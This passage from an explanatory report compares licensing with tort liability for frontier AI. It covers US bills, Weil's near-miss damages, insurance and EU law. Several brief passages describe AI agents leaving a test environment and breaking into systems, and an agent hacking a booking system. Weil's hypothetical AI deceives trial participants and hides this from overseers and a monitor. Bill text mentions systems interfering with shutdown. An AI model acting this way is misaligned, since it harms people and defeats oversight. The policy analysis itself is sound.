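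The belief about lawyers is partly true, because a few legal rights are absolute. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects, however many people this would save. The delay does not treat developers or users that way, so a court could weigh their interests in the ordinary way.

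## Licensing before release compared with court judgment after harm

Somebody still has to do the weighing, and the law can require it before a model is released or after it causes harm. A regulator can block the release until the company has a licence, or a court can make the company pay for the harm.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two systems in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He judged each by how well it leads people to take worthwhile precautions, and at what cost. Four factors decide which system works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party would escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

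### Shavell's factors applied to frontier AI

The usual case for lawsuits starts with the claim that companies know more than regulators about what safeguards cost. If a safeguard costs $4 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, a company that knows this and expects to pay for the harm will buy it. A regulator who wrongly thinks the safeguard costs $12 million won't require it.

Frontier developers know far more about their models than officials do, though OpenAI still missed several warnings before the July break-in. Governments know more about weapons. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead the testing of frontier models. A weapons scientist at one of these institutions might recognise that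 a model's answer solves a problem that real weapons programmes have failed to solve, but might not be allowed to tell the company why the answer matters. Neither side knows enough alone, so the difference in knowledge doesn't clearly favour lawsuits as it would for an ordinary factory.

Companies' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause strongly favours regulation. If the attack from the last section, which would cost $10 trillion, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. But a company worth $500 billion can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $200 million a year would save society five times its cost, but the company would save money by going without it.

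Even a rich company pays nothing if nobody can prove what it did. Shavell pointed to harms that are spread over many people, take years to appear or are hard to trace to their source. Attackers might use three different models, or a downloaded one that leaves the developer with no records. If the victims have only a 50% chance of winning, the company's expected payout falls from $50 million to $25 million. A large enough disaster may also leave no working court to hear the case.

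Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than licensing, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while a licensing office has to examine safe and dangerous products alike. This advantage is small for frontier AI, since only a few companies build the most capable models. In the example, a licensing office that cost $500 million a year would break even if it removed half the expected loss. Shavell's factors therefore favour regulation for catastrophic risks, provided that the regulator can learn enough to regulate effectively.

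### What a licence involves

A licensing law needs a rule for which models require a licence. The simplest rule sets a threshold for the amount of computing used in training. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that licenses inspectors instead of models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ in its Advanced AI Framework, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

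Computing power is easy to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to train capable models with less of it. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be better. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise its computing threshold but not lower it, although the regulator would need to lower it if dangerous models could be trained with less computing power.

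The developer would submit evidence, such as test results, a safety case and an outside evaluator's report. An official would decide whether the evidence is good enough and might attach conditions. For the model that might help with a biological attack, the official could require filters on certain questions, limit full access to vetted laboratories and demand reports of any failure. If the filters later stopped working, the regulator could suspend the licence. Suspension would work for a model that runs on the company's own computers but not for one that people have already downloaded. A developer that is refused a licence or loses one needs to be told why and be able to appeal.

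Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas in a lawsuit the victims normally have to prove their case.

### A licence for safety and a licence for rights

Safety researchers and lawyers have both proposed licensing. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, including the legal scholar Kolt, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which became a standard statement of the safety version. They proposed safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences to deploy frontier models and perhaps even to develop them. They gave three reasons, each of which makes it risky to wait for an accident: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread.

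In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) argued for licensing on grounds of legal accountability rather than catastrophe prevention. In their view, the law had relied too much on reacting to harm, leaving vulnerable people with little or no recourse. They proposed that before deploying a high-risk system, a company should have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do, but the developer would have to justify how the system treats individuals.

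The home-care agency's algorithm would need no safety licence, because it could not kill more than 50 people in one incident. But under Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme, the agency would have to justify the algorithm before using it. Michigan's fraud software would probably have failed such a review. An examiner could have noticed the averaging error by comparing the software's findings with the weekly wage records for a few hundred old claims.

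Shavell's factors support the rights licence for a different reason. Most people never sue over a wrongful refusal, as the small number of appeals in Michigan suggests, even though a state agency could usually pay for the harm. The cost of running a licensing scheme is a stronger objection here than for frontier AI, because thousands of employers, lenders and agencies use software to make decisions about people. A full review of each system could cost more than the errors it prevents, so a rights licence makes most sense where someone could lose their home or income because of a mistake.

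Benefits would also count differently under the two licences. A safety regulator may accept some danger because the model will help find new medicines. Malgieri and Pasquale's examiner would have to refuse a system that discriminates unlawfully, even if it saved a lot of money.

### How Washington blocked a model without a licensing law

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to AI models without a proper procedure for doing so. An executive order of 2 June stated that it did not authorise any compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the company had no reliable way to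 check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this order and the administration's other steps amount to a licensing system in practice. If so, the system began without a published standard. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress in July that the temporary restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models. Anthropic therefore had to comply before learning the standard. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* had a similar complaint, though a company's claim to a hearing in advance is weaker if the danger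 is urgent.

### The proposals before Congress

Members of Congress and companies have proposed several ways to give testing or blocking a legal basis. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | When the government could act | Main power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
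| Senate negotiators' draft | Before release | Demand proof of reasonable care, send auditors, block a model | No text published by mid-September; talks stalled later that month |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development, internal use or release | Introduced 23 July; sponsor has since revised it |
| Cantwell framework | When the most powerful models undergo testing | Have national laboratories test for cyber, biological and nuclear dangers | Announced as a framework |
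| Anthropic's draft | When a model risks more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Block release | Company lobbying for it in October |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | After a listed incident | Order a company to restrict or shut down a model | Introduced 23 July |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Before release | Require testing by the Energy Department | Sponsors sought a vote in September |
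| MONITOR Act | Before release | Refuse approval | Newly introduced |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest example of licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They group it with the revised FRONTIER Act and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with a programme for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

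US Senate negotiators wanted to give AI developers a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Under their draft, the government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a Reuters report, adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors to test products.

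The duty of care comes from negligence law. Courts normally decide what is reasonable case by case, after accidents, but under licensing an official would have to decide before any accident. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. Courts would review the government's decision to block a model instead of a company's responsibility for an injury.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senators disagreed over who should run the tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill until the session after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had also suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, since he thought existing powers were enough.

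The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let very large developers release a model without permission, but they would have to hire an inspector licensed by the Commerce Department. This duty would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The inspector would judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

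This is a rather lenient form of cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of the $10 trillion attack. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion filter that halved the risk would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, but the model passes without it unless the regulator's minimum requirements include one. A court hearing a negligence claim could well find the developer careless for leaving out a precaution worth five times its cost.

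An inspector who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a provisional order, but must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must share the information behind the order and bears the burden of justifying it. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new written finding.

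The company would therefore have an answer within 40 days, far sooner than Eldridge could have had a final decision on his benefits. It would have less protection in court. Except on constitutional claims, a judge could review the order only after it became final, and would then decide whether it was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether the model was safe. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The people who might die in the attack would have no part in the hearing.

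The July text also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another order like the one in June, unless the administration gave a different reason for it. The House referred the bill to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

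Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted companies to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their models. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to do so after certain incidents listed in the bill. These include unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage. They also include a system hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with a shutdown order, even if nobody is hurt, so the government could act before a disaster.

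The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would apply to the July break-in. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were taking part in a test. The government could have replied that the bill describes such testing as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day.

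Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive called for compulsory testing in June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes the bill that the company was promoting by October. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically, and developers could pay the evaluators if this did not affect the evaluators' independence.

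The company's June framework offers several ways to limit the regulator. One would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Another would require the agency to seek a court order instead of issuing one itself, with temporary measures in an emergency. A judge would then decide before the harm occurs, so courts can be part of prevention.

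The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress Docket's *S. 2938* lists giving Congress data for future oversight as one of the bill's purposes. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September.

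Cantwell also wants national laboratories to test the most powerful models. She announced her framework the same day a House Democrat released a draft liability bill, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Objections to licensing

Economists worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, and there is some reason for concern here. Semafor reported that frontier laboratories were giving Senate staff feedback on the negotiators' draft before the public could read it, though advocacy groups were doing the same. Anthropic is promoting a law that would regulate it, but a company can sincerely want a rule and still prefer the version that suits it.

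High spending and revenue thresholds would exempt start-ups from licensing, which reduces the usual fear that established companies will use licences to keep out smaller rivals. Lenient inspectors are a bigger problem. Anthropic itself warns that developers could choose whichever evaluator is easiest to satisfy, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

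The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require inspectors to be independent of the industry, and they could lose their licences if the models they approved turned out to be too dangerous. But it would also protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so inspectors would have little reason to fear being sued for a bad inspection.

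Licensing also causes delay, and the last section showed that a six-month wait could do more harm than it prevents. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), Lieu defends the Kill Switch Act partly by pointing out that it does not slow down how companies build models, and he compares it to crash-testing cars. He concedes that the bill does not cover models that anyone can download, which strengthens the case for checking those before release.

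A regulator may also not know what to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. It warns that Congress might override state laws before officials have developed the tests, leaving a gap. Anthropic also admits that no mature system of independent evaluators exists.

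Courts would also lack much of this knowledge, although they would have an accident to study. A sensible response is to require testing first, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose, and use the results to write the licensing standard. The drawback is that a model could go through the early tests before anyone knows which results should block its release.

### Objections to relying on courts

Bauserman's lawsuit against Michigan took more than eight years. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the July break-in, so by the time a case that slow reached judgment, hardly anyone would still be using the models involved. Defenders of liability can reply that companies start taking precautions as soon as they expect to lose, and that a court can sometimes order a company to stop long before the judgment. But companies need to know roughly what the court will demand, and judges have decided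 few cases about AI agents.

The objection that money cannot compensate the dead is harder to answer. The threat of large damages can still lead a company to save lives, but that threat works better for a self-driving car that might kill three people than for a pathogen whose victims no company could afford to compensate.

Lawsuits, like appeals, can also expose dangers that nobody predicted, and an injured person doesn't need a regulator's permission to sue. Shavell recommended using both systems for many risks, and argued that obeying a regulation should not automatically protect a company from liability. Anthropic's framework takes the same position. A developer could pass every required test and still be held liable for a danger the tests missed.

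## How liability law is being adapted to catastrophic AI risk

People defend tort claims as a way to repair wrongs and deter harm. The first aim reflects corrective justice, the principle that someone who wrongfully injures another person owes that person compensation. The second relies on the fact that a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them.

The two purposes usually support the same rule. Roll Call reported that at the September hearing, Hawley imagined AI agents crashing a hospital's emergency room. If a patient died because the ambulance had to drive to another hospital, and the developer had been careless, making the developer pay the family would compensate them and warn other developers. The purposes support different rules when the developer was careful, when the damage is more than it can pay, or when it took a terrible risk and happened to hurt nobody.

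### What a claimant has to prove

The family would first have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Courts generally expect people to take care not to physically injure anyone they could foreseeably hurt, and after the July break-in a developer would struggle to argue that hacking by AI agents was unforeseeable. Businesses that lost only money would have a harder time, because American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence.

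The family must also prove that the developer breached this duty. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* cites Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, the family would have to show that the developer was at fault in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model. That is hard while the industry has few settled practices to compare the developer's conduct with. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

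To prove causation, the family must show that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had taken the missing precaution. The connection between the developer's failure and the death must also be close enough that holding the developer responsible is fair. If a criminal told the agent to attack, the developer will argue that the criminal's choice broke that connection. Courts often reject this argument when the precaution was meant to prevent that very crime.

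A court can sometimes find fault without understanding how an AI system works. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker when an AI agent does something nobody has seen before, because nobody knows how often a carefully built agent would do the same.

Finally, there must be damage. The patient in this example died, but if the agent had stopped at the hospital's login page, even a very careless developer would owe the family nothing. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A court would award very little for a lost place in a fitness class, even if the same behaviour could do enormous damage elsewhere.

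### The Hand formula and strict liability

To decide whether a precaution was reasonable, American lawyers often use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

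B < P × L.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P is best read as the reduction in probability. In a hypothetical case, isolating a developer's test computers would lower the chance of a hospital break-in from 5% to 1%, and a break-in would cost $100 million. Isolation would then reduce the expected loss by $4 million. The developer would be negligent if it refused to isolate the computers for $2 million but not for $6 million, in which case the victims would bear their own losses.

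Under strict liability the developer would pay the victims in both cases. It still would not buy the $6 million isolation, which would save it only $4 million. But the developer, rather than the victims, would bear the loss that remains after sensible precautions. Even with its computers isolated, it would face a 1% chance of paying $100 million, an expected cost of $1 million, and it might drop a project that earned less than that.

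Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that strict liability also gives companies a reason to invent new precautions, whereas negligence law requires only well-established ones. He considers this especially important for frontier AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Judges applying strict liability do not have to decide what counted as reasonable engineering.

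In theory, the formula already applies to catastrophes. In the earlier licensing example, the $200 million safeguard would remove an expected loss of $1 billion, so omitting it would be negligent. But the court reaches this conclusion only after the attack, when its judgment may be worthless.

### Why ordinary damages fail for a catastrophe

Shavell's analysis showed that damages stop deterring once they would bankrupt the company. The worst disasters may also leave no claimants and no working court. Insurance helps with moderately large losses, but insurers depend on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year. A single model may serve hundreds of millions of people, all of whom would be exposed to the same fault. American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion of capital, a tenth of what the imagined attack would cost.

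### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, because afterward the company might have no money and there might be no court to hear the case. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would award the victims compensation plus punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked. Punitive damages go beyond compensation to punish or deter.

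To deter fully, the award has to reflect how likely the near miss was:

award = (probability of catastrophe × loss) ÷ probability of a near miss.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If there is a 1% chance of a near miss that the company can pay for, the award for the near miss should be $10 million ÷ 0.01, or $1 billion. The company's expected payment before the release then equals the expected loss.

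If the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the award rises to $100 billion, which few firms could pay. The proposal was meant to solve the problem of damages too large for firms to pay, but for the most dangerous models that problem remains.

Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

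This calculation leaves out the chance that no near miss would have occurred. If that chance was 90%, a company planning the trial would have expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Full deterrence would require an award of $20 billion.

Existing law makes even the smaller award difficult. Weil acknowledges that courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which claimants could rarely prove against an AI company. A legislature could abolish that requirement, but it could not override the constitutional limits on punitive damages. The clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court wrote that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy due process. Ten years earlier, in *TXO v. Alliance*, it had upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's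 scheme could have done much more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe would be outside the case.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, see tort law as a way to fill gaps until administrative regulation is in place. They doubt that it can handle very large harms, and worry that judges develop the law too slowly and that some developers will ignore the threat of lawsuits. They also fear that strict liability would discourage innovation.

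Weil replies to the concern about innovation that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. If AI research benefits people who do not pay for it, the government can subsidise it directly instead of letting developers leave victims uncompensated. A legislature could address the slowness of tort law by announcing strict liability and near-miss awards before the first case. This is a fair reply, but it gives up one of the attractions of tort law, that courts can act without waiting for Congress, and a Congress able to pass such a statute could also pass a licensing law.

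Courts may also be bad at estimating the risk. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how a particular system failed. But a regulator's rule can be sound even when the estimate is wrong. An order to block questions about pathogens makes sense whether the chance of an attack is one in a million or one in 10,000, whereas the near-miss award would be 100 times larger at the higher probability. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system deceived 100 patients may also overestimate the chance that it would have caused a disaster.

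The scheme fails if no near miss comes before a catastrophe, because developers would then have too little reason to reduce the risk, as Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*. A model that schemed in the way Hobbhahn described to the Senate would give no warning, because it would hide its intentions until it could succeed. Companies might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without addressing the larger danger. For example, they might train agents to stay away from hospital computers without finding out why the agents break into computers at all. The July break-in is some evidence, though, that warnings do occur.

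Other limits would remain even if near misses were common:

- A company can move its research to a country with weaker liability. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.
- Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and Weil notes that officials respond more to political pressure than to the risk of paying damages.
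- Some contributions to danger are too indirect. If one laboratory publishes methods that help its rivals, and a frightened competitor then releases an unsafe model, no court would make the first laboratory pay.

People who think tort law exists to repair wrongs object for a different reason. Each trial participant would collect $20 million for a $100,000 injury, almost all of it for a catastrophe that did not happen and would mostly have harmed other people. The company owes the participants for the deception and the injury, but it is hard to see why it owes them the rest. Defenders can answer that exposing millions of people to a grave risk is itself a wrong, which is why police arrest drunk drivers who would have got home safely. That is a good reason to punish the company, but it supports a public fine better than a windfall for 100 claimants.

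### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with higher coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital instead, so the requirement would in effect work as a licence. Developers would pay for the risk at release rather than after any harm, so it would matter less whether their founders believed in the danger.

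Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more, refusing to cover those without proper safeguards, and making customers bear part of each loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes.

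Trout finds frontier AI promising in this respect because insurers would have many bad incentives to correct. Developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for market share, and young venture-backed companies tend to be overconfident. Insurers have a mixed record in other fields. Some have funded safety research and even lobbied for stricter rules, while others have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information.

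To avoid those failures, Trout recommends requiring insurance only for the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover the few largest companies, so it would not have to compete on price. An insurer owned by one developer would not meet the requirement. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a stake in the subject but did not fund the research.

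Nuclear power is the closest precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to buy insurance and limits their liability. A pool of insurers provides the first $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any loss beyond that.

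Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a reactor safe and regulators can write the rules, but nobody can yet write such rules for AI. If the law also spares the developer the largest losses, the developer has no financial reason to prevent them. The objection is strong, but an insurance requirement with no formal limit on liability would have much the same effect. If the insurer has $50 billion and an attack costs $10 trillion, the remaining $9.95 trillion is uninsured, whatever the statute requires.

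### What American lawmakers have proposed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks support the White House's preference for lawsuits over new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). In October the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". It did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

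The first major political dispute over liability for AI catastrophes was over California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Critics feared that developers would be held liable for what other people did with their models. Supporters replied that anyone who carelessly caused a disaster could already be sued for negligence.

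Anthropic asked California's legislature to amend SB 1047 to reduce enforcement before any harm occurred and focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. Legislators made some of the requested changes, and Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models based on their cost and size rather than how people used them. Its successor, SB 53, does not impose a general duty of reasonable care. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but gives victims no new right to compensation.

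The table compares the main measures since then.

| Measure | Who might have to pay | What the other side must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate bill) | Developers, and deployers who misuse or alter a system | A defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect |
| Trump America AI Act (Senate draft) | Developers and deployers | Failure to take care to prevent foreseeable harm |
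| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Recklessness by an operator, or a developer's lack of reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act (House draft) | Developers | Harm by an agent, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers, for the largest harms | Intent or recklessness, if the developer has published its safety documents |
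| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | A defect, damage and a causal link |

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. In a statement from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. Victims would then usually sue the developer, the party best able to make the system safer, but they would not lose their claim if the developer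 went bankrupt.

Some courts are already moving toward applying product liability law to AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot developer over a teenager's suicide to proceed. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would instead rely on a duty of care, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

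Hawley and Murphy's bill responds to the break-ins of 2026. It would make operators and developers criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking by their agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

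This approach solves the problem that an agent has no criminal intent, because prosecutors would look at the people who built or ran it. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and criminal law usually requires more than negligence for imprisonment. Every frontier developer now knows that its agents can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would have had difficulty defending its safeguards as reasonable in July, since it had switched some of them off.

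Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would come closest to the strict liability that Ohm recommended to the Senate. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Victims of an attack are third parties because they never agreed to any terms of service. Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care. Trahan released the bill as a draft in October 2026, and Congress has not passed any of these federal proposals.

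Illinois legislators considered the opposite approach in 2026. Senate Bill 3444 would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would have to publish its safety and transparency documents and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. A careless developer that met these conditions would owe compensation if its model killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100. Most laws on catastrophic risk give developers extra duties above such a threshold, whereas this bill removes their liability above it.

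### What the European Union kept and dropped

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for claimants to prove fault. The directive would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

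The new Product Liability Directive is still due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer that refuses to disclose relevant evidence also risks having its product presumed defective.

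Several of the new directive's rules would matter in a catastrophe. If a product's defect contributed to the harm, the manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party, such as an attacker who releases a pathogen, also contributed. The old directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new one removes that option. Manufacturers still have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can remove it. Frontier developers will probably rely heavily on this defence, because their models often do things that nobody predicted.

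The directive only compensates for harm that has happened, so a company owes nothing under it for a near miss. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the July break-in. Nor would it help the woman whose home-care claim an algorithm refused, unless the refusal damaged her health. The withdrawn directive might have made it easier for her to prove fault. Without it, Europe has better remedies for people an AI system physically injures than for people it treats unfairly.

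### What lawyers and safety researchers still dispute

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows certain rules. The Illinois bill has one, and California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have given developers certified by a private body a defence in injury lawsuits. Supporters say companies will invest more in safety if they know what the law requires. But a developer with full protection has no financial reason to look for dangers the rules don't cover, which in frontier AI may be the worst ones. A more modest version would protect a company that followed the rules from punitive damages but still require it to compensate the people it injured.

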